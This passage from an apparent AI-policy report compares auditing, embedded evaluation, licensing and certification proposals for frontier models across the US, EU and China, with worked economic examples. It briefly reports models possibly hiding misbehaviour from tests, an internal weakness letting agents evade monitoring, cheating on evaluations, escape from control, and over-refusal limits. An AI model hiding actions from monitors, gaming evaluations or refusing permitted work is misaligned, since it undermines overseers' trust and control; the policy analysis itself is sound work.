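Private auditors could supply some of the missing staff, but the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable auditors can become when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. The AI industry's arrangements for outside scrutiny differ in who chooses and pays the evaluators, though less than one would expect from their names.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | What happens if the developer disagrees |
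|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer decides, but must publish its practices |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Depends on the evaluator | The developer can limit access or end the work |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No legal consequence |
| Licensed private regulators (proposed) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The regulator can enforce its rules, and the government supervises the regulator |

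California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must cover this in a published safety framework and, when they release a new model, report how far assessors were involved. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

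*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the approach of California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when nobody yet knows which rules will work. Companies design their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies get the power to check their claims. According to the paper, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois (SB 315). But California is currently better equipped to accept companies' claims than to check them, and Singer and colleagues think it needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

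The report's contributors are an example of how few independent experts there are. Since working on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't suggest dishonesty, but they do mean that a strict rule against auditors who have worked for developers, or may soon do so, would exclude many of the people able to do the job.

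Two other California bills from 2025 address auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, would create a public register of AI auditors, set standards for their conduct and let people report misconduct. This would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but it would not by itself require any developer to be audited. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have a defence against some lawsuits over harm, which would give them an incentive to seek certification, but they could still release models without it. If a lenient body approved a dangerous model, people injured by the model might find it harder to win compensation.

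### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators addresses a weakness of ordinary testing. METR had said that a normal pre-release test could not rule out that a model was hiding its misbehaviour, because the necessary evidence was in the developer's internal systems.

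The closest thing to a trial of embedded evaluation was the pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research. The weakness that could have let agents hide their actions from monitoring was in OpenAI's internal systems, so an examiner with only a copy of the model could not have found it. Embedded evaluators could also have been present during the training and internal tests in which the worst accidents of 2026 happened, whereas the reviews under the June order start later.

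But the pilot also showed the limits of the arrangement, because METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published. The Associated Press points out that the companies can restrict what evaluators see and do without their evaluations. An embedded evaluator who causes too much trouble may therefore lose access. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes a financial pressure but leaves the risk of losing access.

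A contract could do more to protect evaluators. The developer could promise them access for a fixed period, let them publish without its approval (except for details that would help attackers), and agree not to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but the evaluators would make a bad decision more embarrassing and harder to conceal. This could be a considerable deterrent for a company that markets itself on safety.

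Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that evaluators inside a company can examine its monitoring and records, while a government can compare several companies, use classified information and warn the people whom a model might harm. Neither company evaluators nor governments have had enough time or independence to show how well the combination would work.

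### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. This resembles how public companies handle their accounts, where directors supervise the managers and an outside firm checks the figures. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas an accountant who signs false accounts breaks the law and can lose the right to practise.

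AI auditing also lacks common standards. Accountants apply shared rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but an AI auditor could check little more than whether a company had followed its own safety framework. Similar audits in the chemical industry had no discernible effect on pollution.

By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "tremendous self-policing". His new AI task force took a firmer line on 9 October, saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported. These reports would help officials learn about accidents like those of the summer, but only after the harm had occurred.

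### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI developers to buy the services of a private regulator. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license any regulator that showed it could achieve them. Each regulator would design its own rules and tests, and developers could choose among the licensed regulators and switch between them.

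Hadfield and Clark think ordinary regulators lack the money and technical knowledge to keep up with AI. Private regulators could pay more for experts, and competition would give them a reason to invent tests that detect danger at lower cost. The government would judge a few regulators by their results, which is more manageable than inspecting every model. Google instead supports a single body modelled on FINRA, which would have no competitors.

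Competition could also make the regulators worse. Developers want cheap and quick approval, so a regulator might attract customers by being lenient, much as the auditors in Gujarat did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring the regulators and revoking the licences of those that fall short. That could work for faults that are frequent and easy to count. If the goal were to reduce jailbreaks, officials could try to jailbreak models overseen by each regulator and compare how often they succeeded.

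The government would have few incidents to count for the rarest and worst harms. If one regulator allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year and another allowed a one-in-a-million chance, both would probably have perfect records after five years, and the lenient one might have more customers. Officials would have to examine the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let them do without.

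No government has set up such a market for advanced AI. SB 813 comes closest in design, but participation would be optional, while Hadfield and Clark would make it compulsory. Their scheme could also be a form of certification if the licensed regulator could refuse a release. Like a public authority, the regulator would then need access to the model, a standard for acceptable risk, and enough independence to refuse a developer that could switch to another regulator.

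## How government certification of AI models would work

Medicines and aircraft need government approval before companies may sell them, and most designs for certifying AI models borrow from those systems.

### What drug approval does

In 1937, an American company sold a new liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, recounts how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

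The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, so a slow review favoured the company. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required evidence that drugs worked. Under some current AI proposals, a slow review would again favour the company.

To get a drug approved, a company tests its toxicity, then runs several phases of trials on patients while the FDA oversees the design and the results. FDA experts then have 6 to 10 months to decide whether to approve the drug. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), an AI Now Institute report, Lenhart and Myers West stress that this process makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to gather. An AI agency could likewise make developers produce evidence on the risk that people lose control of a model. Developers have published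 much less about this risk than about their models' abilities.

The comparison with drug approval has limits because a general AI model has no single purpose and may harm people who never used it. A drug has a stated purpose and dose, and researchers can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Even so, drug trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the 3/n rule implies that its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of cases among millions of patients. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approving them.

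### A model's route through approval

*Certified Safe* is based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration that would oversee a model in five phases. The developer would need the agency's permission to move from one phase to the next.

1. Planning: the developer reports how much computing it intends to use for training. Only models above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) normally need approval.
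2. Before training: the developer applies for permission to train the model.
3. Training: the agency monitors progress and writes a list of requirements for release, while the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
4. Proof: the developer carries out the experiments, and the agency checks the results.
5. After release: the developer maintains the required safeguards, and the agency can order a recall.

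The application to train covers the model's design and training data, a timetable, safety measures, security arrangements for the data centres, and forecasts of the model's abilities at various points in training. The forecasts determine how strict the safeguards must be. A developer that overestimates the model's abilities pays for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them risks a pause in training. Unlike most safety rules, this gives developers a reason to forecast accurately.

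A board of agency officials and independent experts would examine the application and could refuse permission at every step. Certification would start before training, which is an advantage over the current voluntary reviews because the worst accidents of 2026 happened before release. But the agency would have to detect when a developer used a model internally without permission, which *Certified Safe* lists among the main difficulties of enforcement.

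The list of requirements would set the standard of proof. Suppose one requirement is that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts get useful help with a biological weapon from the model. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. The agency would also have to decide which attacks the developer must try, what counts as useful help, and whether an answer that the model cut off halfway is a failure. Most disputes would probably be about those definitions.

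If the agency refused to certify a model, the developer could still add safeguards, repeat an experiment or ask to release the model to fewer people. Under *Certified Safe*, the agency would issue a card stating the conditions of release. It could therefore have approved GPT-6 Astra for the public without its advanced hacking abilities, which is roughly how OpenAI released it.

The agency could withdraw approval when new evidence appeared. Similarly, the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until inspectors had examined them. For a model on the developer's own servers, withdrawal would mean switching it off or restoring an older version. *Certified Safe* also cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad on two 737 MAX aircraft that the FAA had certified.

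*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, proposes three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials know what developers are doing, and ways of enforcing the standards. Licensing is one of several possible enforcement methods, so a government could set up the standards and reporting first and decide about licences later.

### Who has to prove what

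Under an approval regime, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough, whereas under an emergency power the government has to show that it is dangerous. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. An agency with approval powers could have told OpenAI to keep the model back until someone produced a better measurement, but an official with only emergency powers would have had to let the release go ahead.

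Approval therefore protects the public better from dangers that nobody has measured well. It also gives officials a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice the benefits of a model they refused.

### The proposals in Congress

The proposal closest to certification is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The review would cover serious cyber threats and whether the model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

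The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, instead lets developers release models without permission but gives the commerce secretary the power to stop a dangerous one. Senators were also drafting a bill in September, according to Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

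| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | NSA | 30 days, extendable once by up to 30 | Developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from development, release or internal use | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | No review period before release; first order lasts up to 45 days, final order 90, renewable | Commerce secretary |
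| Senate draft (September 2026) | Government judges an advanced model unsafe | In dispute | None reported | Government, though the company can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

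Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if an understaffed NSA missed its deadline. The 1938 drug law and OpenAI's June plan have the same weakness. But if release required explicit approval, a government shutdown or a shortage of examiners could hold back a harmless model indefinitely. A compromise would let developers release minor updates when the deadline passes but require an explicit decision on models that show signs of the most dangerous abilities.

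The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This test resembles the safety case Marcus proposed in 2023, but the verifier's examination would not have to happen before release.

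The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the verifier's recommendations. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to carry them out, though the department's regulations could make some of them compulsory. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as the plants in Gujarat once did. The bill partly corrects for this by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to act on. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but they may also protect themselves by recommending far more changes than a developer needs to make.

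The secretary could issue a first order on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger was too urgent to give one. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

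Under this procedure, officials would have to describe the danger in their order, state what would end the restriction and identify any fix that would help. This would have improved on the suspension of Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic received no specific details of the government's concern. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But they could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as a smaller risk to national security.

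The Senate draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Its negotiators include Ted Cruz, who in 2025 asked Altman how harmful prior approval would be. According to Stan, the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had not settled how much power to give the government. These terms come from anonymous sources, and no text was public in mid-September.

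*Anthropic's draft* gives officials the least power of the four. Only the Commerce Department could act, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused damage on the scale of the draft's threshold. A judge might still have been able to act, since a small break-in can reveal a much larger risk, but the department would have had to prove that risk. The draft seems narrower than the plan Anthropic published in June, under which the government could block a model for failing its tests.

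S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, pausing advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public.

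None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The House had sent the American AI Security Act to two committees, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president can veto what they pass.

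### The European Union: duties without a permit

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. These duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025. The Act is sometimes described as a licensing law, but it does not require developers to get a licence for these models.

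Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

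The developer does not have to wait for the Commission to respond before releasing the model. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to send the Commission a safety report by the time they release the model, or up to 15 working days later in some circumstances. The Commission can then ask questions, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

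The EU has stronger powers than CAISI, which can neither compel a test nor withdraw a model. But a European regulator would normally act after release, which is too late for a model whose weights are already public.

### China: approval that tests mostly content

China already requires something close to approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the service and can reject the filing.

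A technical standard published in February 2024 describes the company's assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and infringements of people's rights. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and run at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The company must also inspect samples of its training data.

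Any certifier could usefully copy the limit on unnecessary refusals, because without it a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything.

China's approval process can take months. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times described a developer that failed its first attempt without a clear explanation and had to guess what to change. Even so, the regulator counted 302 services that had passed by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It doesn't publish how many failed, so outsiders can't calculate the pass rate.

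China's experience shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its companies from competing. It provides much less evidence about whether approval prevents catastrophes, because a model could pass every question about politics and discrimination and still be able to break into a power company's network. The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or models that companies use only internally. The filing process has produced little public evidence, since SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of the Chinese releases it examined.

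### Is there a standard to certify against?

An agency needs a standard before it can sensibly refuse a model. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, accepts that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for safe release, or reliable experiments to test them all. Aviation engineers know much more about why wings break than AI researchers do about why a model ignores an instruction.

But companies already decide whether to release models without such a standard. OpenAI set one of its Critical thresholds for biology after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. A public agency could consult the same experts, publish its reasoning and apply one threshold to every company. It could also start with hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and leave disputed matters such as bias to other laws.

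More seriously, a legal standard may be hard to change once testers discover a flaw in it. OpenAI could quickly replace a biology test in which a badly named variable gave away the answers, whereas an agency might have to consult the public first. A law should therefore specify the harms to prevent and leave the choice of tests to the agency.

Thresholds based on computing power will also go out of date. *Certified Safe* points out that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, but a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a general knowledge test two years later. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, dangerous models may fall below a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse because it would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

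### Enough examiners?

CAISI, which Congress has never formally authorised, has a budget of $10 million a year. A House draft bill from June 2026 would formally authorise CAISI and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to approve the spending separately.

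The workload may be manageable, since few companies train the most capable models. Suppose five developers each submitted six new or substantially modified models a year. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have two or three under way at a time, or about five if it always used the 30-day extension. The agency would have more trouble hiring enough good examiners, because AI companies can pay them much more.

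Gottheimer said in November that private testers could help but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The NSA has the clearances and extensive hacking expertise, but it is less obviously qualified to judge biological risks or whether a model obeys instructions. An agency could charge developers for reviews, as the FDA has charged drug companies since 1992. The fees would pay for more staff, but an agency that depends on fees from a few companies may become reluctant to displease them.

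### Would certification protect the largest companies?

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, so a costly approval process could keep smaller rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and the current proposals exempt most of these organisations. According to Baker Botts, the June framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

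A developer must meet both conditions to fall under the FRONTIER Act's verification duty. A very well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would therefore be exempt, however dangerous its models were. Emergency orders under the Act could still apply to it, but there would be no licensed verifier to warn of a danger. Anthropic's version would cover the laboratory because either condition is enough.

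Companies can also influence the officials who regulate them. Anthropic drafted a bill that would govern its own conduct and bar all other agencies from suspending a model, which would have been useful to the company in June 2026. The company's interest is a reason to read the draft carefully but not to dismiss it, since a company may know from experience where a procedure went wrong. Publishing decisions would make favouritism easier to detect. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders and developers to publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports, but it exempts the reports held by the government from freedom of information requests.

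Federal rules could also remove existing protections. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, including any requirement to obtain a state certificate before release. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but people in states with strict rules could have less protection if federal officials enforced it weakly.

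### Open weights and foreign models

An agency can refuse permission to publish a model's weights, but it can't recall them once they are published. It would also have to test an open-weight model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Such a model might therefore fail where an equally capable model on the developer's servers would pass. This reflects a real difference, since a developer can still fix or withdraw a model on its own servers after a mistake, but developers of open models would see it as unfair.

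To limit the spread of a dangerous model, the FRONTIER Act extends emergency orders to modified copies and to new models trained largely on the model's output. But an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would probably not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights and runs them at home.

Foreign developers are also hard to regulate. The government could stop American businesses from selling access to an unapproved Chinese model such as Kimi K3, but it couldn't stop a criminal abroad from using it. If an American agency refused to certify an American company's model while a foreign company published an equally capable one, the refusal would achieve little beyond costing the American company money.

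That objection is strongest when foreign models are about as capable as American ones. When American developers are ahead, a refusal can delay attackers' access to a new ability and give defenders time to repair their software, which is what Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. An agency would need to know what foreign models can already do before deciding whether a refusal is worthwhile. CAISI's published assessment of Kimi K3, done with the UK's AISI, is the kind of evidence it would use.

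### Free speech

American courts are hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring official permission to speak or publish, but they have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Another appeals court ruled against export licences for encryption code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but later withdrew that opinion. The free-speech argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company behind Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

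If courts treat a model's release as speech, the procedure for blocking it will matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system because it lacked certain safeguards. Under the ruling, the censor must prove that a film is unprotected, and any ban before a court decides must be brief. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the government would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable because it would keep most challenges to a first order out of court for up to 45 days, although a developer could still challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. Full certification would be the hardest to defend on this ground, because the developer would have to prove its case before releasing anything.

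The government could reply that it was regulating what a product can do, such as break into a hospital's computers, rather than the ideas it expresses. Courts allow more regulation of conduct than of opinion, so a law limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. An American law that made a model's release depend on its political answers, as China's rules do, would almost certainly fail.

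## Whether certification would block learning from use

Even if courts upheld a certification law, it could make AI less safe. Waiting for approval would cost developers money, and it might also keep them from finding faults that appear only when people use a model.

### The claim and its proponents

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato defend iterative deployment in their 2025 book *Superagency*. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from the book, Hoffman argues that society discovers the future collectively and that experts and regulators can't design it in advance. He says developers should therefore release widely and "learn as we go", because this makes it easier to change pace or strategy when new evidence arrives. Fortune (2023) reported his comparison with cars, which he said society would not have today if it had considered only the crashes and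 none of the benefits.

Hoffman has a stake in the matter. He led the first investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, served on its board until early 2023 and has been on Microsoft's board since 2017. He discloses all this and says he invests because he expects the technology to do good. *Reid Hoffman's Superagency* (2025) quotes him as "more regulatory cautious than anti-regulation", and he wants regulators to begin by working out how to measure the harms that worry them. That is sensible, but measuring a harm before anyone suffers it requires the kind of test a certifier would demand.

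In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a more general case for letting developers go ahead by default instead of requiring approval first, which he calls "permissioned innovation". He argues that trial and error produces knowledge, and that nobody sees the useful products a cautious rule prevented. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), he and a co-author add that developers update AI systems every week or even every day, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them.

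In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that licences would leave the most advanced models to a handful of companies, limiting who could learn from their use. Thousands of products would then run on the same model and share its weaknesses. They think a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits would find more of the risks.

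Together, these points make a serious argument. Some faults appear only when many people use a model for purposes that nobody planned, so they stay hidden while the model waits for approval. Once it is approved, its developer may avoid improving it because every change risks another wait. Fewer companies can afford certification, so fewer people notice one another's mistakes. Certification could therefore leave the public with an approved model that has more undiscovered faults than it would have had otherwise.

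The argument contains three separate effects, and a law could reduce each in a different way.

| Effect | What goes unlearned | What would reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | How people use the new model and what goes wrong | Short deadlines, and limited use during the review |
| Frozen versions | Whether a correction works | Advance approval for specified kinds of change |
| Fewer developers | What other designs and other examiners would have revealed | Exemptions for smaller developers, and access for outside researchers |

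The loss of developers is probably the least serious problem for current proposals, because most cover only a few very large companies. That loss could grow if officials later extended the rules. Lyons predicts in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that compulsory vetting would harm competition and do little for security. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warns in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even a voluntary review could come to favour established companies.

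Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that a licensing rule for large companies would work for a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* suggests that, as of 2026, restricting AI models would gain only a few months. It recommends putting the effort into resilience instead, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and faster repair of software. But it treats voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild step that, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. Its main objection is to a licensing system that keeps expanding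 as models get cheaper. A 30-day review is easier to defend against that objection than a permanent ban, since even a few months is long enough for the review to be useful.

### A worked example

A made-up example can show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that releasing a new model to everyone would produce benefits worth 10 a month, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause harm of 300 a month. The developer can follow one of three policies over two months.

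With full release, the expected value in the first month is 10 − (0.05 × 300) = −5. If the model is flawed, the developer discovers this by the end of the month and withdraws it. There is a 95% chance that the model is sound and still in use, so the expected value in the second month is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The total is 4.5.

**Staged release.** The developer gives the model to 1% of users for a month, which cuts the benefit and the harm to a hundredth. The first month is worth 0.1 − (0.05 × 3) = −0.05. If the trial is sure to reveal any flaw, the second month is again worth 9.5, and the total is 9.45.

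Under review, nobody uses the model in the first month, while an examiner catches 80% of flaws. The chance that the model is flawed and still passes is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. In the second month, the possibility of a sound model adds 9.5 to the expected value and the possibility of a flawed one adds 0.01 × (10 − 300) = −2.9, for a total of 6.6.

Staged release has by far the better total, as its supporters would expect. But suppose the whole harm of 300 can occur even when only 1% of users have the model, because one of them uses it to make a weapon. The first month of staged release is then worth 0.1 − (0.05 × 300) = −14.9, and its total drops to −5.4.

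| Policy | Total if harm depends on the number of users | Total if 1% of users can cause all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Staged release | 9.45 | −5.4 |
| One-month review | 6.6 | 6.6 |

In the second case, staged release does worse even than full release, because it runs the same risk and gives up most of the first month's benefits. Between the two extremes, staged release does better than the review as long as the trial can cause less than a fifth of the full harm.

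The ranking also depends on whether the trial reveals every flaw. If it catches only 80%, as the review does, staged release is worth 6.55 and the review 6.6, which is nearly equal. The two policies lose about the same amount of benefit to delay, because a trial with 1% of users makes the other 99% wait. The objection that certification would lose a month of benefits therefore also applies to a month of staged release. If the harm is small enough to survive, the choice depends mainly on which method finds more flaws.

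A developer could also run the trial while the examiner works. If each method catches 80% of flaws, and whether one misses a flaw is independent of whether the other does, only 4% of flaws get past both. The total then rises to 8.87, well above the total for either method alone. The second method adds nothing if it misses the same flaws as the first.

Each extra month of review reduces the net benefit by 9.5, so with these numbers a review is better than immediate full release only if it takes less than about 37 days. If the flaw could do ten times as much harm, even a year-long review would be better. A sensible deadline depends heavily on these figures, and nobody knows their true values for a real model.

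The calculations so far count everyone's gains and losses. If the developer instead receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm, full release is worth 18 to the developer, staged release about 9.6 and a review 9.3. A developer seeking only profit would therefore choose full release, even though it is the worst policy for everyone combined, at least where harm depends on the number of users.

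### What the economic models assume

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models the same choice more formally. The full release in the example matches a case in the paper with no discount for later benefits. In the model, a planner who wants the best result for society over two periods decides what share x of the economy will use AI in the first period. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ.

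Gans's most important assumption is that the planner can learn only from use. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x. A planner who allows no use learns nothing, no matter how long they wait.

When people can stop using AI after bad news, the planner should release it fully if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight given to the second period. Otherwise the planner should not release it at all. (This threshold follows from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, which prints a minus sign in the denominator.) With the example's figures and δ = 1, the limit is 20/310, or about 6.5%. Without any learning it would be only b/d, or 3.3%. The example's 5% lies between the two, so full release is worthwhile only because of what it teaches. This is the best formal support for the claim that delay can block valuable learning.

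But the same model does not support a small trial. If the chance of detection is proportional to the share of users, a trial with 1% of them has only a 1% chance of exposing a flaw, and a month without bad news lowers the planner's belief that a flaw exists from 5% to just 4.95%. This assumption seems too pessimistic for a popular product, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have been five million people, enough to reveal a fault as common as flattery. It may be too optimistic for rare and secret misuse, which even a full release might not reveal until it was too late.

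Gans also considers AI that people can't stop using once they have adopted it. This gives the planner a reason for caution, and a partial release is often best. If the chance of harm in the example were 3%, the payoff would be highest from releasing to about 56% of users in the first month. At 5%, the planner should release nothing. In a later essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments that expose harms while there is still time to limit the damage. He opposes pausing development, but a certifier could still decide when to enlarge the experiments.

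Acemoglu and Lensman make the opposite assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns whether a disaster is coming as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. Each month without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If λ is the rate at which a disaster would appear, the odds that one is coming fall in proportion to e^(−λt) after time t without one. For example, if the starting probability is 5% and a coming disaster would take a year to appear on average, the probability falls to 1.9% after one year without a disaster and 0.7% after two.

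In this model, some sectors of the economy can't go back to the old technology after a disaster. A planner should let a sector switch when the immediate gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. More sectors pass this test as a disaster comes to seem less likely, so the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

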